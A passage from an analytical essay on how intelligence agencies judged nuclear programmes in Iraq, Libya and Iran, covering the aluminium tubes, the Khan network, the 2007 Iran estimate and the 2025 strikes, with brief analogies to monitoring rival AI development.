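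Judgements differ on how close Iraq had come to a bomb. In 1990 Jafar expected that by 1993 or 1994 Iraq would have its centrifuges ready and enough uranium for one bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that it would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year by 1997. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq "stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability". Reiter is more sceptical, because Iraqi scientists still had to design the explosive lenses that squeeze the core and the device that starts the chain reaction. Before the war Iraq also tried to make a bomb more quickly from the enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, but did not finish.

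If Iraq would have had a bomb in the mid-1990s, the official forecast was a few years too late, an error about as large as the CIA's on the Soviet bomb. The agencies were much more wrong about the programme's size. Iraq had put thousands of people and several billion dollars into it, and the agencies had missed most of the sites.

### A clock with no known start

Throughout the 1990s the agencies believed that Iraq intended to rebuild its programme but had not yet begun. They thought that once it began, it would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. In October 1997 their joint committee on nuclear intelligence noted that six years had passed since the war and said it could not be certain whether the five to seven years had already started. On that reasoning, Iraq might have the material within a year, or not for seven years or more.

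International inspections ended in 1998 after Saddam obstructed them. The agencies concluded that Iraq now had more opportunity to cheat, but in December 2000 they still saw no major steps towards rebuilding. Their view changed after March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy.

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. US intelligence agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. They normally took months to produce an estimate but had about three weeks for this one. The published excerpts, in the CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002), give several timeframes in which Iraq might have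 a bomb.

| Assumption | First nuclear weapon |
|---|---|
| Iraq obtains weapon-grade material from abroad | Several months to a year after obtaining it |
| Iraq makes its own material | 2007 to 2009 |
| Iraq gets suitable tubes in 2002 and already has everything else it needs ("much less likely") | 2005 to 2007 |
| State Department's dissent | No date |

Most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and declined to offer "a timeline for the completion of activities it does not now see happening". The majority's estimates ranged from months, if Iraq bought fissile material, to seven years, if it made its own. Enrichment plants take years to build and might be detected, whereas a smuggler could move enough material for a bomb in a car. A rival could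 similarly shorten its path to advanced AI by stealing a copy of a finished model.

### The aluminium tubes

The case that Iraq had restarted enrichment depended mainly on the tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they were for centrifuge rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the machines. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. All the agencies agreed that Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges, and the CIA emphasised this agreement when it briefed policymakers, but it didn't settle what Iraq wanted them for.

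In the WMD Commission's view, the agencies could have answered this question at the time. The tubes matched the dimensions and alloy of those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless judged them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

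The size of the order also pointed to rockets. Tests at Oak Ridge indicated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with rotors that small to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run. An army needs many rockets because it has to replace those it fires. The State Department's bureau noted the quantity and how little effort Iraq had made to keep the purchases secret.

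Other details looked suspicious only to people who already believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances. The tolerances seemed excessive for rockets, but they were looser than engineers usually want for fast-spinning equipment. After the war the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, heard that engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate, and in some cases to look effective to a demanding boss. That doesn't fully explain the tolerances, since Iraq was also accepting lower-quality tubes for its rockets. But the group found no sign of a programme to build a centrifuge with these tubes.

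### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. It relied on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Other agencies found the African reports unpersuasive, and none gave them much weight. The estimate could therefore report that most agencies agreed, although the agency with the most nuclear expertise had rejected the main argument and used supporting evidence that the WMD Commission calls "gossamer". If the agencies had voted on each argument, giving extra weight to the experts on tubes, they might well have rejected the case for a revived programme.

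Politics may have influenced the department's position. Its analyst told the commission that nobody had pressured the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

The reports about Africa came mainly from a foreign intelligence service and described a deal for Iraq to buy 500 tons of uranium concentrate from Niger, which it would still have had to enrich. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal, but the CIA did not examine them closely for months. When the IAEA received copies, it quickly found forged signatures, misspelled words and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA recalled its reports in April 2003, after the invasion.

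The estimate was also wrong about other weapons. Its claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories depended almost entirely on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and did not give American officers direct access. The Defense Department's human intelligence service passed on nearly 100 of his reports but disclaimed responsibility for checking them. That many reports can look like strong confirmation even when they all come from one person. Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons site.

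Analysts also misread satellite photographs. The United States more than doubled its imagery collection on suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 through 2002, but chemical-weapons analysts did not know how far coverage had increased. They saw more activity at ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq had stepped up its work there. Much of the apparent increase may have come from the extra photographs. Analysts who begin watching AI data centres more often will need to avoid the same mistake.

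### Why the second mistake followed the first

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, had done no nuclear weapons design since, and had become less able to restart the programme. Scientists had moved to other work or left the country. Much of the activity the agencies had reported did not exist, but they were partly right about Saddam's intentions. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he still aspired to nuclear weapons and wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, though with a focus on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons.

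During 2002 analysts worried, as the National Intelligence Council later put it, that they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". They had correctly learned from 1991 that Iraq hid things well, but this led them to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding. Hardly anything Iraq said or did could then have counted in its favour. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story. Informants who said Iraq had no banned weapons seemed to analysts to be spreading disinformation.

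The Senate report found that analysts fell into "group think" and gave too little weight to contrary evidence. Britain's Butler Review criticised over-reliance on questionable human sources, the Arms Control Association reported. It also found that some British assessments leaned towards the worst case and applied a different burden of proof to Iraqi declarations. British analysts were more careful about the tubes, noting that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

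Iraq's own behaviour made the error much easier to make. Saddam had to persuade the outside world that the weapons were gone to get sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran to suspect that he still had some. Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles without keeping proper records, and it obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing incriminating to hide. In 1995 it released documents it had long concealed, which convinced inspectors that it must be hiding more. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam had stopped the programmes. His generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and some did not believe him.

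The agencies therefore could not fairly be expected to have known that Iraq had nothing. The WMD Commission makes the narrower and more convincing complaint that in twelve years they did not produce one paper examining whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. A better estimate in 2002 would probably have resembled the dissent by the State Department, which saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme. Even the State Department, though, believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons-related capabilities.

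### How far the estimate led to war

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement. But the commission wrote that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. In Britain, the Butler Review also found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to the Acronym Institute.

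Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment (2004) objects to putting all the blame on analysts. He argues that the public American assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002 and broke with the earlier consensus only in the October estimate, as the government was making its case against Iraq. The timing suggests political influence, but the analysts had begun to change their minds earlier. Curveball's reports started arriving in 2000, under President Clinton, and the CIA adopted the centrifuge theory in 2001. Pressure to conform could still have discouraged analysts from reconsidering. The intelligence officer responsible for the Middle East told the commission that analysts had grown more convinced that war was inevitable while the estimate was being prepared. He also said that he did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence available.

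There is better evidence that policy came before the estimate. The White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, months before any classified estimate existed. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out that Vice President Dick Cheney was saying Iraq was developing nuclear weapons before the agencies had finished the estimate, and that Congress, rather than the administration, had requested it.

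The estimate still mattered. Congress voted to authorise force within two weeks of receiving it, and Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the agencies' intelligence, including Curveball's claims, when he argued the case at the United Nations in February 2003. Qualifications such as "we assess" had disappeared from the key judgements during the rushed drafting, which made the judgements look more certain than the evidence justified.

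By then inspectors were back in Iraq. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that the Niger documents were forgeries and that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. A more accurate estimate might have won the administration fewer votes in Congress and less support abroad, but it probably would not have prevented the war.

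## Libya, 1997–2003: a programme exposed through its supplier

While American agencies were misjudging Iraq, they were also learning about a real nuclear weapons programme in Libya, mainly by watching its supplier, a smuggling network under the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. They learned fairly accurately what Libya had bought, but greatly overestimated how quickly Libya could use it to build a bomb.

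### What Libya bought

In the 1970s Khan took European centrifuge designs home to Pakistan from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a company involved in an enrichment plant. He used a network of foreign suppliers to equip Pakistan's own plant. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* describes how he later used the same network to sell nuclear technology for profit.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) traces Libya's dealings with Khan to January 1984, when he offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official. Libya declined because it lacked the engineers and industry to use it. It agreed to buy in 1991, but the next year the United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya over the Lockerbie airliner bombing, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya returned to Khan's network in 1995, and in 1997 it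 received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more.

These were L-1s, an early design with aluminium rotors. In September 2000 Libya also received two L-2s, a more advanced design that uses very strong steel. It then ordered 5,000 L-2s and later raised the order to 10,000, with all the supporting equipment. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) puts the price at $100 million to $200 million. The finished plant would have made enough weapon-grade uranium for several bombs a year.

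Libya never came close to finishing an enrichment plant. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant links many of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its gas to the next. Libya began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 L-1 centrifuges in late 2000, but had completed none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. L-2 parts began arriving in large quantities that December, but none were rotating parts. Libya had also bought a precision workshop and a stock of the special steel, so it may have planned to make the rotors itself. Inspectors found the L-2 parts in unopened boxes in January 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). Foreign experts had trained Libyans in welding, gas handling and quality control, but Libya said nobody had given them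 practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge.

Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that is heated into a gas and fed into centrifuges. It had imported 2,263 tons of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, but could not convert it. The conversion plant it had bought from a Japanese company in the 1980s came without assembly instructions or the equipment for making hexafluoride. Khan's network agreed to supply 20 tons of the compound and delivered about two, in three cylinders. One cylinder held depleted uranium, which has already lost much of its uranium-235. Even if all of it had been natural uranium, two tons of hexafluoride would have contained only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 25 kilograms, so even a perfect enrichment plant could not have made a bomb from this supply.

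In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Libya told inspectors that it had not checked whether the documents were credible. The IAEA called this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment, but its inspectors never found any sign of work on a weapon.

### Watching the seller

During the 1990s intelligence services picked up scattered clues that Khan was discussing sales abroad. By April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was reporting that enrichment equipment was being supplied to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya, and that Khan was involved. By September it had noted that Khan's network was preparing to mass-produce centrifuge parts. In 2002 it reported that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had his own production facilities in Malaysia, and it concluded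 that his network was central to every part of the Libyan programme. American agencies had also learned by 2000 that centrifuge shipments were going to Libya, and they later discovered that Khan had supplied the weapon design. Most details of how they found out are still secret. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, has said that spies penetrated the network over several years.

Libya could keep foreigners away from its scientists and buildings, but Khan's network depended on outside subcontractors, banks and shipping companies. The IAEA traced its manufacturing and shipping to 13 countries. Anyone the network dealt with might talk, or leave records that a spy could copy. Watching the seller also revealed Libya's plans before there was much to see in Libya. Satellites could not have photographed the planned 10,000-centrifuge plant, because Libya had not built it. The WMD Commission found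 that technical collection, such as satellite pictures and intercepted signals, had contributed little to assessments of the nuclear programme. Smuggled AI chips likewise pass through sellers and shippers whom an intelligence service could watch.

The agencies noticed the trade late, two or three years after the first L-1s reached Libya. They let it continue for about three more years because by acting they would have alerted Khan and lost their sources. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, cites Tenet's defence that moving too soon would have stopped a few shipments and left the network able to grow back. Meanwhile, Libya received its uranium hexafluoride, the weapon documents and thousands of centrifuge parts. The delay did little harm in Libya, which could not use what it received, but it would have been far more dangerous with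 a competent buyer. A government planning to sabotage a rival's AI project would face a similar choice, since an attack may reveal how the attacker knew where to strike.

### The BBC China

On 20 March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, a senior British intelligence officer flew to Washington to report that Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi, and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service, wanted to discuss their country's weapons programmes. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met the Libyans secretly in April, May and August. In September they saw Muammar Gaddafi himself, who said he wanted to "clean the file" but balked at inspections.

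Meanwhile, the agencies were tracking centrifuge parts on their way from Khan's factory in Malaysia to Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 3 October, with German and Italian help, they had the ship diverted to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials removed five containers holding thousands of parts. The ship's papers listed the contents as used machine parts.

Four days later a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. They replied that the people who arranged the shipment had done so before the talks began, without knowing about them. This may have been true, since Libya had ordered the centrifuges well before 2003. Libya then agreed to let in a team of American and British experts, who arrived on 19 October. According to Tobey, the Libyans were still holding back, especially on nuclear matters. The agencies showed them more evidence in late November.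 During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and acknowledged having Khan's weapon design materials. Libya publicly renounced its programmes on 19 December.

Even with its sources inside the network, the West did not have a complete list of what Khan had sent. Officials at Taranto overlooked one container of L-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004 and which Libya reported to the IAEA. Libya also said some of the parts it had ordered had never come. A State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a 2004 news report, offered three explanations: Khan's suppliers had cheated Libya, the parts had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them.

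### Right about the purchases, wrong about the bomb

Libya's disclosures allowed the WMD Commission to compare what American agencies had believed with what was there.

| Subject | Judgement before December 2003 | What Libya declared or inspectors found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment | Libya was buying centrifuge equipment from Khan | Large deliveries from Khan, and some surprises that remain classified | Right |
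| Uranium concentrate | Libya had bought it from Niger | 2,263 tons from Niger | Right, though perhaps slightly low on quantity |
| First nuclear weapon | As early as 2007 | No complete cascade and no sign of weapon development | Much too early |
| Mustard agent | At most about 100 tons | About 24 tons | Too high |
| Chemical bombs | About 1,000 of one size | More than 3,500 unfilled munitions, including that size | Probably too low |
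| Biological weapons | At least a small research effort | No programme | Unconfirmed |
| Missiles | Libya was trying to extend the range of its Scuds | Work to extend their range | Mostly right, but low on some elements |

The largest mistake was the date of the first nuclear weapon. Before 1999 analysts had treated Libya as an "inept bungler", because it had little advanced industry and few trained scientists. After they learned what it was buying, they brought forward the date by which it could have a weapon, from 2015 in a 1999 National Intelligence Estimate to 2007 in the estimate of December 2001. The older view had underestimated what Libya could obtain, but it was right that Libya would use it badly. The commission blames the change partly on the agencies having collected far more intelligence about purchases than about what happened to the goods afterwards, which led analysts to treat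 buying as progress.

The analysts did hedge. The CIA warned in February 2002 that technical difficulties could lengthen the timetable, and the 2001 estimate assumed that foreigners would help Libya make its material and develop a weapon. The estimate also gave only a date when Libya *could* have a weapon, with no date by which it probably would and no probability that it would succeed. Like the CIA's mid-1950 date for the Soviet bomb, 2007 was a limit that readers could easily mistake for a forecast. It was also a poor limit, because the 2001 estimate had not allowed for the difficulties Libya actually faced, as a new estimate acknowledged in 2004.

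It is less certain how far Libya was from a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich report that IAEA inspectors believed in late 2003 that Libya was three to four years from starting its enrichment plant. It would then still have had to enrich uranium and build a weapon. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), which summarises the book *Unclear Physics*, is harsher and concludes that Libya "never even got close". Scientists often failed to turn up for work. Staff left some equipment in its packaging because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and when other machines broke, nobody knew how to repair them. Sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes. The book draws on archives and interviews and is probably the better guide to what Libyans could do alone, but it is harder to know how much Khan's people might have done for them.

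Spies in Gaddafi's inner circle might not have corrected the CIA's estimate. Saif al-Islam and the head of the nuclear programme both said in later interviews that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold in late 2003. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* calls this "clearly unrealistic". The two men had some reason to exaggerate what Libya had given up, but they may well have believed the five-year figure, because Gaddafi knew no nuclear science and his scientists told him only what they chose to. An intercepted conversation between Libya's leaders might have seemed to confirm the CIA's estimate. A technician in the workshops would have been a better source, because he could have said how many centrifuges were running and how often they broke. A government that counted a rival's imported AI chips would likewise need to find out how many were installed and working.

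The CIA's political analysts judged Libya's intentions better than its weapons analysts did. They saw that Gaddafi was trying to mend relations with the West and thought that giving up his weapons would be a natural next step, but they did not feel able to predict it while Libya was still buying parts. At their request, a CIA team that tests alternative hypotheses wrote a paper on the possibility in July 2003. By then, Libyan envoys had been discussing giving up the weapons with Kappes for three months, though hardly anyone at the agency knew.

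### How much Libya volunteered

Libya asked for the talks, opened its sites and handed over its equipment, so the case may make the agencies look better than they were. In a January press report carried by Zawya (2004), officials said that Libya's buying had been more successful than anyone had realised and that only the inspections had revealed this. Another American official called the programme "much further advanced" than expected.

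These remarks are hard to reconcile with the WMD Commission's finding that the agencies had judged Libya's purchases fairly accurately. Secrecy may explain some of the difference. Tenet often briefed only the president on the operations against Khan, so things a few officials already knew would have surprised many of their colleagues. The Bush administration also had a reason to make the programme sound formidable, because it had failed to find the weapons it expected in Iraq. The commission had access to the classified estimates, so its account is more reliable than the anonymous remarks.

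The order of events also supports the agencies. They knew about the centrifuge shipments by 2000 and stopped the BBC China before Libya had let in any experts, so intelligence had already established that the programme existed and roughly what it was buying. But the evidence on progress came largely from Libya itself, and the agencies did not learn how little it could do with its equipment until it let them look.

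It is less clear that intelligence made Gaddafi disarm. Libya wanted an end to sanctions and isolation, so it had offered in the 1990s to discuss its weapons, before the agencies penetrated Khan's network. The seizure probably made him disclose more, and sooner, than he had intended.

Libya's account was also incomplete. The history it gave the IAEA in December 2003 left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, which inspectors learned about in 2007 from members of the network. Libya then supplied more details, but had few documents from the period. The IAEA could describe many of Libya's statements only as "not inconsistent" with the evidence, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement. Gaddafi also kept several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent. The American and British teams did not find them, and the agencies apparently did not know about them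 until Libya's interim government announced their discovery after his overthrow in 2011.

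## Iran, 2002–2026: known stockpiles, disputed intentions

Foreign agencies knew what Libya had bought but not how little Libya could do with its purchases. In Iran, inspectors at times knew almost to the kilogram how much enriched uranium the country had made, but they could not tell whether its leaders meant to turn the uranium into a bomb. American agencies and the Israeli government publicly disagreed about Iran's intentions in the months before Israel attacked in June 2025.

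### Natanz and Fordow

In 1992, after press reports of undeclared nuclear sites, Iran let IAEA inspectors visit anywhere they chose. As Treverton (2013) recounts in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, everything they saw was consistent with peaceful nuclear power. Then in August 2002 an Iranian dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a secret heavy-water plant at Arak. In March 2003 a private research institute used commercial satellite pictures to identify two large underground halls for centrifuges at Natanz. Western agencies seem to have known about Natanz before the dissidents announced it, but it is still unclear how early they found it or how well they understood it.

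Iran's agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret did not in itself break the agreement. But inspectors found in 2003 that Iran had failed to report nuclear material and the places where Iran processed and stored it. That November the IAEA reported "no evidence" that this undeclared work was connected with weapons. American intelligence agencies later concluded, with high confidence, that Iranian military bodies had been developing nuclear weapons until that autumn.

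The agencies did better with Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. The American, French and British leaders revealed it together on 25 September 2009, and American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. They had waited to disclose it until work inside made its purpose clear, since a tunnel can have many uses. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant four days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year.

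Fordow supported a 2007 American judgement that Iran would probably use covert sites if it made weapon-grade uranium. It fits less well with another judgement from that year, that Iran had probably not resumed covert enrichment work by mid-2007. Satellite pictures the IAEA later obtained indicated that construction at Fordow had resumed in 2006, although Iran maintained that it chose the site for enrichment only in the second half of 2007.

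### The 2007 estimate

In May 2005 American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They had nearly finished an update with much the same conclusion when new intelligence began arriving in the first half of 2007. Analysts reexamined the old evidence in light of it, checked whether Iran might have planted it, and wrote an annex on what else it could mean. The finished National Intelligence Estimate had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. The agencies had also begun to require formal reviews of every important source after the Iraq estimate.

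At the start of the estimate, the agencies reversed their earlier position, judging with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They had moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007, but thought it was at least keeping the option open. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme.

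A footnote limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and covert work on uranium. It excluded the declared enrichment at Natanz, which Iran had resumed in January 2006 and which the United States was trying to stop through sanctions. Treverton mainly criticises the key judgements for not explaining that the supply of enriched uranium, rather than weapon design, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. The halt therefore barely affected the timetable. The agencies still thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. They called late 2009 possible but very unlikely, and the State Department's bureau thought Iran was unlikely to manage it before 2013.

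This forecast turned out well. In April 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate that Iran would need about two months to produce enough material for one bomb. The forecast was also clearer than the one for Libya because it gave a probable range and warned readers against relying on the earliest date.

President George W. Bush published the key judgements in December 2007, although the agencies had written them for officials who already knew the subject. He expected them to leak, and the United States had used its earlier assessments to win support from other governments. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush found that momentum for new sanctions faded, and he wondered whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq. In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, Phillips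 (2008) objected that the published summary left out the evidence behind the reversal.

Critics also questioned what had caused the halt. The agencies attributed it mainly to international scrutiny after the exposure of Iran's secret work. Henry Kissinger pointed out that the United States had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq, which could have frightened Iran into stopping. If Kissinger was right, Iran might have restarted once American forces were tied down there. The agencies had taken about four years to discover the halt and were not sure they would quickly detect a restart.

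The main finding has lasted. American intelligence chiefs repeated it for years, which shows they saw no reason to retract it but does not independently confirm it. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with some scattered work afterwards and no credible sign of any after 2009. The agency relied partly on intelligence from member states, but also on its own inspections.

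### From 60% to weapon grade

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits meant to keep its breakout time at a year or more. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb once it decided to. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%; weapon grade is about 90%.

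Inspectors continued to measure Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' past operating records.

The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran had 440.9 kilograms, 10.5 times that amount, which was enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

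Most of the enriching was already done. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far a plant has separated its isotopes. A plant that takes in *F* kilograms of feed and turns out *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste does this much work:

W = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

Here *p*, *t* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and V is a standard function of that share:

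V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

If Iran starts with natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235, and leaves waste that is 0.3% uranium-235, making 42 kilograms at 60% takes about 6,100 kilograms of natural uranium and 5,270 units of enrichment work. Enriching those 42 kilograms to 90% yields 28 kilograms of product and 14 of waste. This takes another 28 × 1.758 + 14 × 5.771 − 42 × 0.081, or about 127 units. By enriching to 60%, Iran had therefore done roughly 98% of the work needed to reach 90%.

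| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium needed for 28 kg at 90% | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71% (natural) | 6,100 kg | 0% |
| 5% | 533 kg | 71% |
| 20% | 127 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% |

Enriching uranium to 60% takes more than two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%, because enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238. By the time a plant reaches 60%, it has reduced 6,100 kilograms of uranium to 42.

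Starting from uranium at 60% greatly shortens breakout time. Suppose a plant has 1,000 centrifuges that each do 5 units of enrichment work a year, a plausible figure for Iran's better models. It would need about 13 months to make one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium, but only nine days from uranium at 60%. Both figures leave out the time needed to prepare and fill the machines. A state in a hurry would also leave more uranium-235 in the waste, and so use more than 42 kilograms per bomb. Even 100 centrifuges, which a state could hide in a fairly small building, could make enough for a bomb from 60% uranium in about three months.

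The IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it had lost access to the workshops where Iran made and assembled them. Even before the 2025 war, inspectors knew the size of the uranium stock far better than they knew Iran's ability to enrich it elsewhere.

### Why breakout is not a bomb

Breakout time covers only the production of weapon-grade uranium, which is usually still a gas compound at that point. Iran would then have to convert it to metal, shape the metal into a core, and build the explosives and neutron source that set it off. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could make the material in 10 to 15 days but would need several more months to build a weapon.

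The number of months depends on the type of weapon. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) describes earlier reports that Iran was interested in a crude bomb, which would be hard to put on a missile but might still deter an attack. A warhead for a long-range missile has to be much smaller and survive the flight.

In 2007 enriching the uranium was the slow part of building a bomb, and Treverton could reasonably call weapon design a "well-understood engineering chore". By 2025 Iran had nearly finished the enrichment. Much of the remaining time would go on weapons work, which a few specialists could do in ordinary laboratories. Whether they were doing it depended on what Iran's leaders had decided, which analysts could not learn from a better count of the uranium. Foreign analysts would face a similar problem with an AI company that already had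 all the chips it needed, because the remaining work would be research they could not see.

### The split of 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators that, in the American agencies' view, Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. She also said that a long-standing taboo against discussing such weapons in public was weakening, which probably encouraged those in the leadership who wanted them.

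Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on 13 June that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons, and could have a weapon within a year or even a few months. After Israel attacked, President Donald Trump sided with it over his own agencies and, according to ABC News, said publicly that Gabbard was "wrong".

The Americans and Israelis both accepted the IAEA's figures for Iran's uranium. The Americans gave most weight to whether Khamenei had ordered a bomb, while the Israelis focused more on work that would shorten the time needed to build one if he did. Both could have been right, because scientists can do that work without an order to build a bomb. Israel published little of its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how far the work had gone. Israel also had more to lose by waiting, because it is a small country within range of Iran's missiles, and it could reasonably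 act on evidence that the Americans found insufficient.

On 12 June the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the same day. The IAEA arranged to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

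### What the bombs destroyed

The United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later. Trump declared the enrichment plants "obliterated". A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, suggested that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

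These assessments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different tasks. Rebuilding Natanz and Fordow as they were might well take years. Starting a few centrifuges elsewhere would take much less time, and a few would be enough because the uranium is already enriched to 60%. American agencies later judged that Iran might have lost only about six months if it had begun repairs at once, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, citing a July 2026 New York Times report.

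The greatest uncertainty was about the uranium. Before the attack Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and in February 2026 ThePrint reported that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the uranium enriched to 60% was still intact. Nobody had been able to check. The IAEA had stopped inspections when the bombing began and then withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September it agreed to a procedure for the inspectors' return, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the stockpile.

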